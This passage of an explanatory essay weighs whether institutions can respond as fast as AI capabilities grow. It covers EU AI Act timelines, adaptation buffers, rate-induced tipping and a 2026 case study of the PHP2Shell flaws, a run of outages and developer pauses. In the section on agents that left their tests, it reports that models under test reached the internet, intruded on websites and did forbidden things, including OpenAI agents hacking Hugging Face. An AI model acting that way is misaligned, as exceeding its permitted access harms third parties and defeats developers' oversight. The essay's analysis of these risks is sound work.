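The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. The EU postponed them in a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (2026). It did so partly because the technical standards that companies would need in order to comply weren't ready.

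The response to chat assistants took less time than the whole law. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared. The resulting duties began 32 months after its launch, and the Commission could enforce them after 44 months. In METR's measurements, GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete tasks of about 3.5 minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, the month the duties began, managed about 214 minutes. If we allow for a later correction that lowered recent figures by up to 20%, task length grew 50 to 60 times between the two releases.

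Europe did take some action during the 32 months. Companies often prepare for a law before it applies, and regulators can use older laws, as Italy did when it acted against ChatGPT within four months. The legislators also allowed for some growth in the computing power used to train models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can change that number without a new law.

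The July 2026 amendments also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material with effect from December 2026, about 11 months after the abuse of Grok began. That is quick for legislation, but both this ban and the rules for general-purpose models were added to bills already under discussion. A problem that appears when no suitable bill is available may take considerably longer to address.

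### Adaptation buffers

Whether a response comes in time also depends on when a dangerous ability reaches the people who would misuse it. Developers of the most advanced systems usually have an ability some time before others get it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer. During this period, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI, and they can prepare.

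The interval ends because the cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly. According to Bernardi and colleagues, training GPT-3 in 2020 had an estimated computing cost of $4.6 million or more, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. At that rate, matching that performance would cost about $46,000 after four years and $4,600 after six. A wealthy group therefore gets the ability years before a lone amateur. But a theft or leak can end the interval at once. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company made it available to researchers.

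Toner thinks that trying to keep a dangerous ability from everyone else forever would fail, and would require increasingly intrusive surveillance as the necessary computers became cheaper. She would rather use the buffer to train the operators of power grids and water systems, give defenders the best AI tools, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of new abilities, and researchers can do so by forecasting those abilities earlier.

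If people get F months of warning before an ability exists and another B months before it spreads, a response that takes L months leaves them exposed for:

L − F − B

With L = 24, F = 6 and B = 6, they're exposed for a year. Buffers can also overlap. If a new dangerous ability appears every six months and each needs two years of work, people have to run four such programmes at once, often with the same experts.

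Estimates of B differ. Toner wrote that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put the gap between the most advanced abilities and publicly available ones at no more than a few months. If they're right, most of the preparation has to start before the ability exists.

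Toner doesn't claim that buffers will be long enough. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption and international conflict, she would be pessimistic about society's chances. She also limits the idea to misuse by people. A buffer helps because the first people to have a dangerous tool are fairly responsible, which is much less reassuring when the danger is that the first developer loses control of it.

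### When a system can't keep up

A system can fail because its surroundings change too fast, even if it could have settled at every level along the way given more time. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) describes this as rate-induced tipping. Most people think of a tipping point as a level, such as a temperature above which an ice sheet melts. The paper is about the climate, but the mathematics is general.

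In their simplest model, a disturbed system drifts back towards a resting point, and outside change keeps moving that point. If the point moves at a steady speed r and the system has a recovery time τ, the system follows at a distance of r × τ. It loses track of the resting point if this distance exceeds some limit R, so to keep up it needs:

r × τ < R

A system that recovers twice as quickly can bear change that is twice as fast.

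A second model shows how sharp the failure can be. Let y be the system's position relative to its moving surroundings, r the speed of outside change and μ a fixed positive number. Then:

dy/dt = y² − μ + r

A steady state requires dy/dt = 0, which means y² = μ − r. Because y² cannot be negative, a steady state exists only while r is no greater than μ, and at r = μ it is no longer stable. If μ = 1, the system rests at y = −1 when nothing outside is changing and at y = −0.5 when r = 0.75. Above r = 1 there is no steady state, and y grows without limit, because the system can follow its surroundings at a speed of at most μ.

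The same 10-unit change in the surroundings can have different outcomes depending only on its speed. At r = 0.5, the change takes 20 units of time and the system keeps up throughout. At r = 2, it takes 5 units of time, but after about 1.6 units the system can no longer recover, even if the change stops.

A system that is starting to fail can also look as if it is coping. At r = 1.01, just above the limit, the system takes about 29 units of time to reach the point of no return, and for about 25 of those it stays between −0.3 and 0.3. An observer who checked during that time could easily conclude that it had settled. Ashwin and colleagues also show that a system already under strain can tolerate only slower change. If it starts at y = 0.8, it fails at any speed above 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

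The equation shows that a system can survive any number of slow changes and fail at a fast one of the same size, so surviving slow changes doesn't guarantee surviving fast ones. It doesn't show that societies behave this way. Nobody has measured a critical speed for a society or knows how to express a society's condition as a single number like y. People can also do things that the equation leaves out, such as hiring more inspectors when they see a problem coming, which would raise μ.

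### The case that institutions set the pace

The best argument against worrying about speed is that AI laboratories don't control it, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will change society over decades, through the same slow processes as electricity and the internet. They count both of those as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

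*AI as Normal Technology* separates several stages that people often run together. The first is invention, such as a new way to train models. The next is application, when someone builds a useful product with it. The last is diffusion, which begins with early adopters and ends with organisations, laws and habits changing to suit the technology. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrated the stages with large language models as the invention, an AI code editor as the application, and individuals making simple apps as early adoption. His final stage was extreme personalisation, which might mean software made for one person's needs.

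Each stage has its own speed limit. AlphaZero, an AI system, surpassed every human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because their makers had to test each version on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its maker's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make cautious buyers wait. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software to make predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

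The later stages also slow down the earlier ones. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* argues that developers need feedback from real use to improve their systems, and that much of what an AI would have to know to do a job is in employees' heads. If so, invention can't run far ahead of diffusion for long. A forecaster who uses capability doublings to measure the speed of change is measuring only the fastest stage.

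Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual evidence that AI is spreading at record speed. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, distinguishes deployment, when an ability becomes available, from diffusion, when people use it enough to change what they do. Almost a year after OpenAI put "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users turned to them on any given day. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor say adoption *feels* so fast because each new AI ability reaches everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it. People came to the internet more gradually, as computers and connections became cheaper.

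If this view is right, the next advance should be gradual too, which would support the argument from past absorption. The evidence available in spring 2026 also fit this view well. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) observed that three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, American growth was about average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and pay were still rising even for radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate.

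But some of the speed limits depend on people's choices. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep supervising AI because poorly controlled systems make bad business sense, and they want regulation to strengthen that incentive. Second Thoughts points out that this partly assumes people will resist the temptation to hand over control as AI gets better. A company that sees competitors save money by removing human checks may well remove its own.

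In their newsletter, they acknowledge that chatbots' harmful effects on some users' mental health surprised most observers, while widely predicted harms to elections did not materialise. They conclude that institutions must be able to react quickly to effects nobody foresaw, which is a demanding standard for the institutions behind the AI Act. They also admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. They doubt that this would lead to superintelligence because they think the main limits on AI's power are outside the system, where a better design can't remove them.

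### Using AI to respond faster

AI could also shorten L. In computer security, attackers and defenders have often been able to use the same tools. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of fuzzers, programs that feed software vast numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have found faults on a superhuman scale for years, and anyone can download one. Yet they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because the people who maintain a program can inspect it more closely than an attacker can.

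Bernardi and colleagues hope governments can build on this by encouraging developers to give defenders the most advanced systems first. If defenders use those systems to find and repair faults before attackers can exploit them with weaker, widely available systems, progress in AI could make everyone safer.

How much time this saves depends on where the delay is. Suppose a response takes 24 months, of which six go on finding the problem and designing a remedy and 18 on approval, funding and installation. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the total falls to:

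0.6 + 18 = 18.6 months

If capability doubles every four months, it grows about 25-fold during the response instead of 64-fold. That's an improvement, but the slow part of the response takes just as long. If AI made every step ten times as fast, the response would take 2.4 months and capability would grow by only about 50%. Making every step that fast would require officials to approve things faster and hospitals to install them faster, including the repairs to faulty software that became an urgent problem in autumn 2026.

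Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect defences to improve on their own. They recall a time when the early internet was so poorly defended that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended now, and they want public money spent on testing and repairing those systems. They also think the US government is bad at this sort of work, because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. They are therefore much less confident that institutions will defend people quickly than that institutions will limit how fast AI spreads.

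### A century in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse see much more danger in speed. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in a decade or less. To illustrate, they imagine the past hundred years happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project, which took about three years to build and use an atomic bomb, would take less than four months. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days.

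The thought experiment of technology changing ten times as fast is alarming because people would still need about as long as before to hold an election, train a doctor or think through a difficult decision. If everything sped up equally, including discussion and sleep, nobody would notice a difference. With only technology sped up, about 66 years of technological change at the old rate would fit into the 79 months between the first proposal of the AI Act and its duties for high-risk uses.

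MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to help with many of the resulting problems, but not with all of them in time. Some decisions may come before AI is good enough to help, and some may be hard to reverse. The first country to gain a powerful new weapon, for instance, could use it to deny others any say in how the weapon is controlled. People therefore have to plan for such decisions in advance.

Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits are a serious objection. Faster thinking doesn't make a clinical trial finish sooner if researchers have to wait five years to see whether patients survive, and someone still has to build the factories. A century of ideas in a decade could therefore produce much less than a century of changes in daily life. But the atomic bomb fits this objection poorly, because it changed international politics when only one government had it, long before nuclear technology had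 spread through the economy.

### Whether harm must wait for diffusion

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that diffusion will be slow. The project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. The group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative users of AI, when the most aggressive ones determine how fast it spreads. Hospitals buy prediction software slowly, but doctors can ask a chatbot about a patient without anyone's approval. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

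Such figures can make AI use sound more drastic than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that surveys of doctors often count routine tasks, such as writing up dictated notes. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor think even this use is sensible, since an unreliable tool can still catch errors.

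The AI Futures Project has a better argument, which is that a few hours of use can have large effects. News outlets reported in 2025 that a chatbot might have suggested the formula behind new American tariffs, though the government denied it. Whether or not that happened, an official could get such a formula in a single conversation, which would barely register in statistics on working hours. The group also thinks that AI laboratories, governments and the military matter more than all other users. A laboratory can use its newest system on the day it finishes it. If that system speeds up AI research, a rapid takeoff could begin while most companies are still choosing a chatbot.

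The two sides disagree less about the speed of diffusion than their titles suggest. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan base their forecast about jobs on slow diffusion, but they treat misuse differently because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. The important question is therefore which harms can occur only after AI has spread widely.

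| Harm | Who has to adopt AI first | What else slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of many office jobs | Most employers in a field | Budgets, contracts and reorganisation |
| Widespread errors in medical treatment | Many doctors or hospitals | Regulation and liability |
| An attack on a hospital's computers | One criminal group | The hospital's defences |
| An engineered epidemic | One group of terrorists | Materials, equipment and practical skill |
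| Loss of control during development | One developer | The developer's own safeguards |

For the first two harms, the normal-technology view is persuasive, and the calm since 2022 is decent evidence about what comes next. People would see trouble in some workplaces before it reached most of them, and they would have years to go through the adaptation cycle. Slow diffusion doesn't protect people in this way from the third and fourth harms. Their protection comes from the work of defenders and the practical difficulties that attackers still face. An engineered epidemic, for example, requires materials and laboratory skills that a chatbot can't supply.

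The two camps disagree most about loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks, like benefits, arise when people deploy a system, not when they develop it. OpenAI was still testing the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so this is a counterexample in the ordinary sense of "deploy". A defender could answer that OpenAI had in effect deployed them by letting them run where they could reach the internet, and that better containment would have stopped them. That may be true, but then the limit on the speed of change is the developer's own precautions. The courts, customers and cautious hospital managers who slowed earlier technologies had no chance to slow this one.

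## Testing the forecast on the events of 2026

Chat assistants mostly answered questions, and people decided what to do with the answers. In 2026 AI systems increasingly took actions on computers directly. Some broke into other companies' systems during tests, and others helped researchers find faults in software that runs most of the world's websites. These systems differ in kind from a slightly better chatbot, so the year is a partial test of whether society can absorb new AI advances as smoothly as it absorbed past ones.

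It is also a fairly easy test, because computer security has decades of practice at finding and repairing faults. The field has agreed ways of warning suppliers before the public, and national agencies issue alerts. If society can adapt quickly to AI anywhere, it should be able to here. Trouble would therefore be a bad sign for less experienced fields, though success would be little evidence that they could adapt as well.

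### What the argument would have predicted

The weakest version of the argument predicts only that AI won't make an essential function fail, which would be level 4 on the scale used for chat assistants. OpenAI's November 2025 forecast that daily life would feel surprisingly constant is close to this. If the argument is also about adaptability, it predicts that people will notice new problems and fix them before they do serious damage.

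An AI-caused failure of hospitals, banking or air travel would count against the weak version. The version about adaptability would be less plausible if repairs fell behind the discovery of new problems, if repairs did a lot of damage themselves, or if developers slowed down because they doubted that repairs would be enough. The last is the weakest evidence, since developers could be wrong about society or have commercial motives.

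These criteria are less strict than a forecast made in January 2026 would have been, because anyone who sets them after the events already knows roughly what the results will be.

### The head start for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software faults. The restricted release gave defenders an adaptation buffer in which to prepare. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the model as proof that advanced AI posed "very real risks" to cybersecurity, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Biological Risks May Soon Follow'*. He thought biological risks might be next.

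The buffer seems to have been short. By early August, about four months after the restricted release, researchers at the security firm Calif had used another company's AI tools to build working attacks on PHP, a programming language for websites. The researchers were defenders in OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, so their work doesn't show that criminals had caught up. But Google has reported stopping criminals who had used an AI model to help find a previously unknown flaw in a widely used administration tool. According to IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*, Google and the tool's maker intervened before a planned mass attack.

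In that case, defenders responded in time. But a head start helps only if someone uses it to make the repair, and in August the fix for the PHP flaws was still more than two months away.

### Agents that left their tests

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Since then, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported that models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Some models reached the internet and intruded on websites, though without significant consequences so far, according to Tahiti Infos' French-language report *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*.

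That is level 1 for the public, but it disrupted the developers enough to change their plans. Besides its September pause in training and evaluation, OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could use AI models to secure its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress in capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

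If these pauses helped prevent anything worse in the autumn, protective work deserves the credit, and we learn little about how society would have coped with development at full speed.

### How the PHP flaws became urgent

PHP is a programming language that web servers use to build pages when visitors request them. About 75% of websites whose programming language can be identified use it, according to *European governments shut down online services as hackers exploit critical PHP vulnerability* (2026). In October, its developers fixed two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

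Both flaws involve data left over in a computer's memory. In one, if PHP runs out of memory while setting up the data for a visitor's request, its clean-up routine may treat the half-finished data as valid. In the other, data from one request can remain in use after PHP has released the memory that held it, and a later request may then rely on it. An attacker who carefully arranges the leftover data can make PHP run the attacker's own code.

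PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years but did not see it as an immediate concern because it seemed too complex to exploit, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). A researcher at Wiz, a security firm that found the flaws independently, told WIRED that no attacker could have used the bug, "at least, not a human one" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*).

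That gives AI slightly too much credit. In ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, the security consultant Daniel Card said that people at Calif decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004. Still, AI had made a tolerable risk intolerable, even though the old code was the same. Engineers everywhere have postponed repairs because an attack looked too difficult, and they may need to review all those decisions at about the same time.

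### A leak and an early fix

The maintainers planned to release the fix on 22 October, after giving suppliers time to prepare, but the plan failed within a day. The times below are in UTC and come from the PHP Foundation's account, relayed in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), and Amazon's, quoted in Richter's *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (2026).

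| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy server records an attempt to exploit the flaws. |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers spread on forums and social media. |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP's developers bring the release forward by a day. |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of an attack. It deletes the video, but copies spread. |
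| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon finds the first of several demonstration attacks. |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, releases repaired versions more than six hours early. |
| 21 October, about 14:00 | PHP's developers publish the fix. |

The PHP Foundation criticised Chainguard because attackers can compare repaired software with the old version to find the flaws. According to Adevărul's Romanian report *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP*, Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised but told POLITICO that attackers were already using the flaws, a claim others disputed. The attempt on Amazon's decoy gives him some support, since somebody evidently knew about the flaws four days before the announcement, but it doesn't show that anyone had used them to break into a real system.

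At least one leak was innocent. According to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, a self-employed consultant posted the reference numbers to warn other PHP users after being told there was no embargo. The procedure for secret repairs depended on every recipient knowing the information was secret.

### Governments take their own sites offline

On 21 October the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA told organisations to install the fix immediately or take their systems offline. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws*, CISA had not yet seen anyone exploit the flaws, but the NSA thought attackers probably would. British and Japanese officials gave similar advice.

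Many organisations had already shut down systems. Finland's state IT provider took government network services offline. In the Netherlands, the national cybersecurity agency, the Port of Rotterdam and several hospitals shut down their websites. Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its advice on the flaws. Denmark lost its national school communication platform for a time, and France's Interior Ministry took down local government sites. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution, a minister told parliament.

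Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by that night. It had put protections in place about nine hours before the announcement, including for customers who pay nothing. The number of attempts doesn't show how many servers attackers entered, and a firewall rule may not stop a new version of the attack.

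### How quickly the repairs spread

Almost a week after the fix came out, the research firm Censys counted 11.2 million PHP services running a repaired version and 32.5 million running a vulnerable one, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). That is:

11.2 ÷ (11.2 + 32.5) ≈ 26% repaired

Repairs peaked at about 4.3 million services a day on 22 and 23 October and then fell sharply. Roughly three quarters of the repairs Censys could see came in those two days.

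The true share could be quite different, because another 60 million services did not report their version. About 11% of all the services were repaired if none of those had the fix, and about 69% if they all did. Some services that looked vulnerable were safe, because Linux suppliers often add a fix without changing the version number. A month after the fix, Censys still classed more than half of over 50 million exposed servers as unrepaired, according to Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026).

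The spread was slow partly because around 73% of PHP installations ran versions too old to receive regular support. PHP's security team made emergency fixes for some of these versions, but site owners still had to know that their sites ran PHP and find out who was responsible for updating it. Automatic updates to WordPress, the most popular program for running websites, did not update PHP itself.

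Some organizations were also far more able to make repairs than others. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems by the end of November. The PHP Foundation had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors maintaining software that most of the web depends on. Society can adapt much faster where a rich company is protecting itself than where everyone relies on the same few people.

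The maintainers nevertheless kept working through the problems. On 23 October they disclosed a related flaw, judged that it affected only unusual set-ups, told users which setting to switch off, and left the fix for the next regular release. That release, on 19 November, repaired 18 flaws, seven of them critical, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). A security firm had found one of the critical flaws with AI. An adaptable institution should sort urgent repairs from less urgent ones, as the maintainers did, but 18 more flaws in a month suggests that the work won't end soon.

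### Why so few attacks succeeded

By 23 October the security firm CrowdStrike had seen only probing and failed attempts to exploit the flaws, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*. Three days later CISA listed the flaws as exploited and gave federal agencies until 29 October to deal with them.

The confirmed damage grew after that. Check Point, a maker of security equipment, reported attacks on its own products from 30 October. In some of them, the attackers installed backdoors or destructive tools. Another firm identified dozens of compromised firewalls, and suspected China-linked hackers used PHP2Shell to enter a network affiliated with the US government. Palo Alto Networks first reported that attackers had used the flaws against a European government, but later said it couldn't confirm how they had got in.

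Repairs and shutdowns probably prevented some break-ins, but the flaws were also hard to use. An attacker needed to know how a particular copy of PHP arranged its memory, and a wrong guess usually crashed the program. CrowdStrike thought a single attack that worked everywhere was unlikely. This was partly luck, because the people responding had done nothing to make the flaws hard to use. Tens of millions of services were still unrepaired after a week, so if the flaws had been easy to exploit, the same response could have led to a far worse outcome.

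Some people called the wider run of disclosures that month "Black October". In a lecture given while it was happening, published as OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, the speaker said that in his own view, not the company's, it was one of the most significant sets of cybersecurity events in history. He may be right about the number and depth of the flaws, but his description fits the damage less well, since most of it came from owners deliberately shutting down their sites.

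### The outages of November

Three weeks later, large American services began failing one after another.

| Date | What failed | Reported cause | Link to repairing flaws found by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft 365, for almost 24 hours | A defect unnoticed since July, a shift in traffic and reduced capacity | Possible: the defect was in an earlier fix |
| 13 November | Departing flights nationwide, for about four hours | A new router overloaded an ageing network | None known |
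| 13–14 November | Workday, which runs payroll and staff systems | A recovery test connected itself to live databases | None known |
| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | None known |
| 17 November | The NSA's classified internal network | Scheduled maintenance | Possible: one report mentions security patches |
| 17 November | Apple's iCloud and other services | An internal update | None known |

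This account of what caused the outages relies mainly on Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages* and TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026). On 18 November, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton told a House committee that nobody had coordinated the failures and that no foreign state was behind them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said intelligence agencies had "zero evidence" of hostile involvement, Hindustan Times reported.

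Many people found it hard to believe that so many outages were a coincidence. TechRadar cited an analysis by the AI researcher Rohit Krishnan that found this was probably the worst run of outages since August 2013. But 13 years contain almost 700 weeks, and one of them has to be the worst. Reporters also start looking for outages once there have been two or three, so they cover failures that would hardly be national news in a quiet week, such as the one that took down the National Weather Service's website for about an hour.

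The outages could still share a cause other than an attack. Several began when somebody installed, updated or tested something, and AI is giving engineers more flaws to repair and less time to do it. A simple model shows why that could matter:

expected outages = number of changes × chance that each change causes an outage

If a company makes 1,000 changes a month and one in 1,000 causes an outage, it can expect one outage a month. If it has to make twice as many changes, and haste doubles that rate, it can expect four.

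IBTimes UK suggested in its headline that the race to stop hackers may be behind the outages. This is established for October, when organisations shut down services while they repaired flaws that AI had helped to find, but it is a conjecture for November. Microsoft's defect was in a fix it began installing over the summer, but the public explanations don't show that AI found the original problem or that Microsoft hurried. The router that stopped the flights was part of an equipment upgrade. To test the conjecture, we would need to know how many changes these organisations made in 2026 compared with earlier years, and how many went wrong.

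### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. It also said that it had paused the general release of new frontier models, would now wait 14 days after training each one before using it to help develop others, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

Amodei said the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. If so, Anthropic acted because it judged in advance that its safeguards would otherwise fall behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI was surpassing people in one field after another and that developers needed to slow down enough to steer safely. He still considered a full stop neither possible nor desirable.

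The measures are modest, though six weeks matters in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build its successor. That is four to six times as long as Anthropic's self-imposed wait. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called the company's standards "woefully inadequate". He also reported that outside evaluators were not getting all of the employee-like access the laboratories had promised them.

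The delay is imperfect evidence of what Amodei believes, because Anthropic's shares had begun trading eleven days earlier and a reputation for caution may help the company with customers and legislators. The delay also mostly concerns whether developers can control and secure their own models. Amodei could be pessimistic about that and still expect hospitals and banks to manage well.

### Success or emergency

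People who see 2026 as a success can point out that researchers found the PHP flaws before any known attack, that a fix was available within hours of the emergency warnings, and that services came back. On this view, the episode is at level 1, with perhaps a few victims at level 2.

People who see an emergency can point to the same days in October, when several governments switched off public services at a few hours' notice because they had no other certain protection. That fits level 3. Level 3 requires that the measures were needed, and some experts now think the threat was overblown. But the officials had to decide before anyone knew how difficult the attacks would be, and given what they knew, level 3 is the better rating for October.

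No event in the record reached level 4 because of AI. The halt to American flights came closest to the failure of an essential function, but it has no known connection with AI. The weak version of the forecast therefore passed the test. The prediction about adaptability was less accurate, because repairs spread slowly and the protective shutdowns caused some of the harm.

The developers' pauses, like the Y2K repairs, can count as adaptability, but then nobody can use them to show that slowing down is unnecessary.

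### Accounts that already differ from the record

Less than a month after the fix, ITPro reported that some experts thought the PHP threat had been overblown and that only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed. Card, one of those experts, added that earlier break-ins might still come to light. By 19 November, Cybernews had reported dozens of compromised firewalls and the breach of the government-affiliated network. Relying only on the early view that the threat was overblown would make the episode seem smoother than the evidence supports.

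Other accounts make the events sound worse than the record supports. Jones (2026), in *This Is A Cyber Attack. All Day*, quoted a professional hacker who was sure that the November outages were "definitely a cyber attack", although every organisation involved had denied it and he offered no technical evidence. Published counts of cancelled flights also vary enough to make the week look either mild or terrible. Hindustan Times attributed more than 2,000 cancellations to the air traffic failure. Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks* gave about 9,200 for that day, citing the tracking service FlightAware, and Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) gave about 12,500.

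### What later evidence could settle

The most useful evidence would be a count of the servers that attackers entered. Installing a fix doesn't remove an intruder who is inside, so some break-ins from October may not show up for months. Investigators could also compare organisations that shut down with similar ones that stayed online. If those that stayed online weren't broken into more often, the shutdowns were probably unnecessary, and level 1 would look more accurate.

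Repair times for the next serious flaw would show whether people had learned from earlier ones. More than half of the exposed PHP servers still appeared vulnerable after a month. If half of the affected systems have the next fix within a week, that would be good evidence of growing adaptability. If reaching half takes a month again, the October response was a temporary effort with little lasting effect.

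Final reports on the November outages could show whether the fixes involved addressed flaws found by AI, and whether engineers skipped their usual tests to install them sooner. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Its decision will be more informative if it publishes what it measured, because a company under commercial pressure could resume training whether or not its safeguards had caught up.
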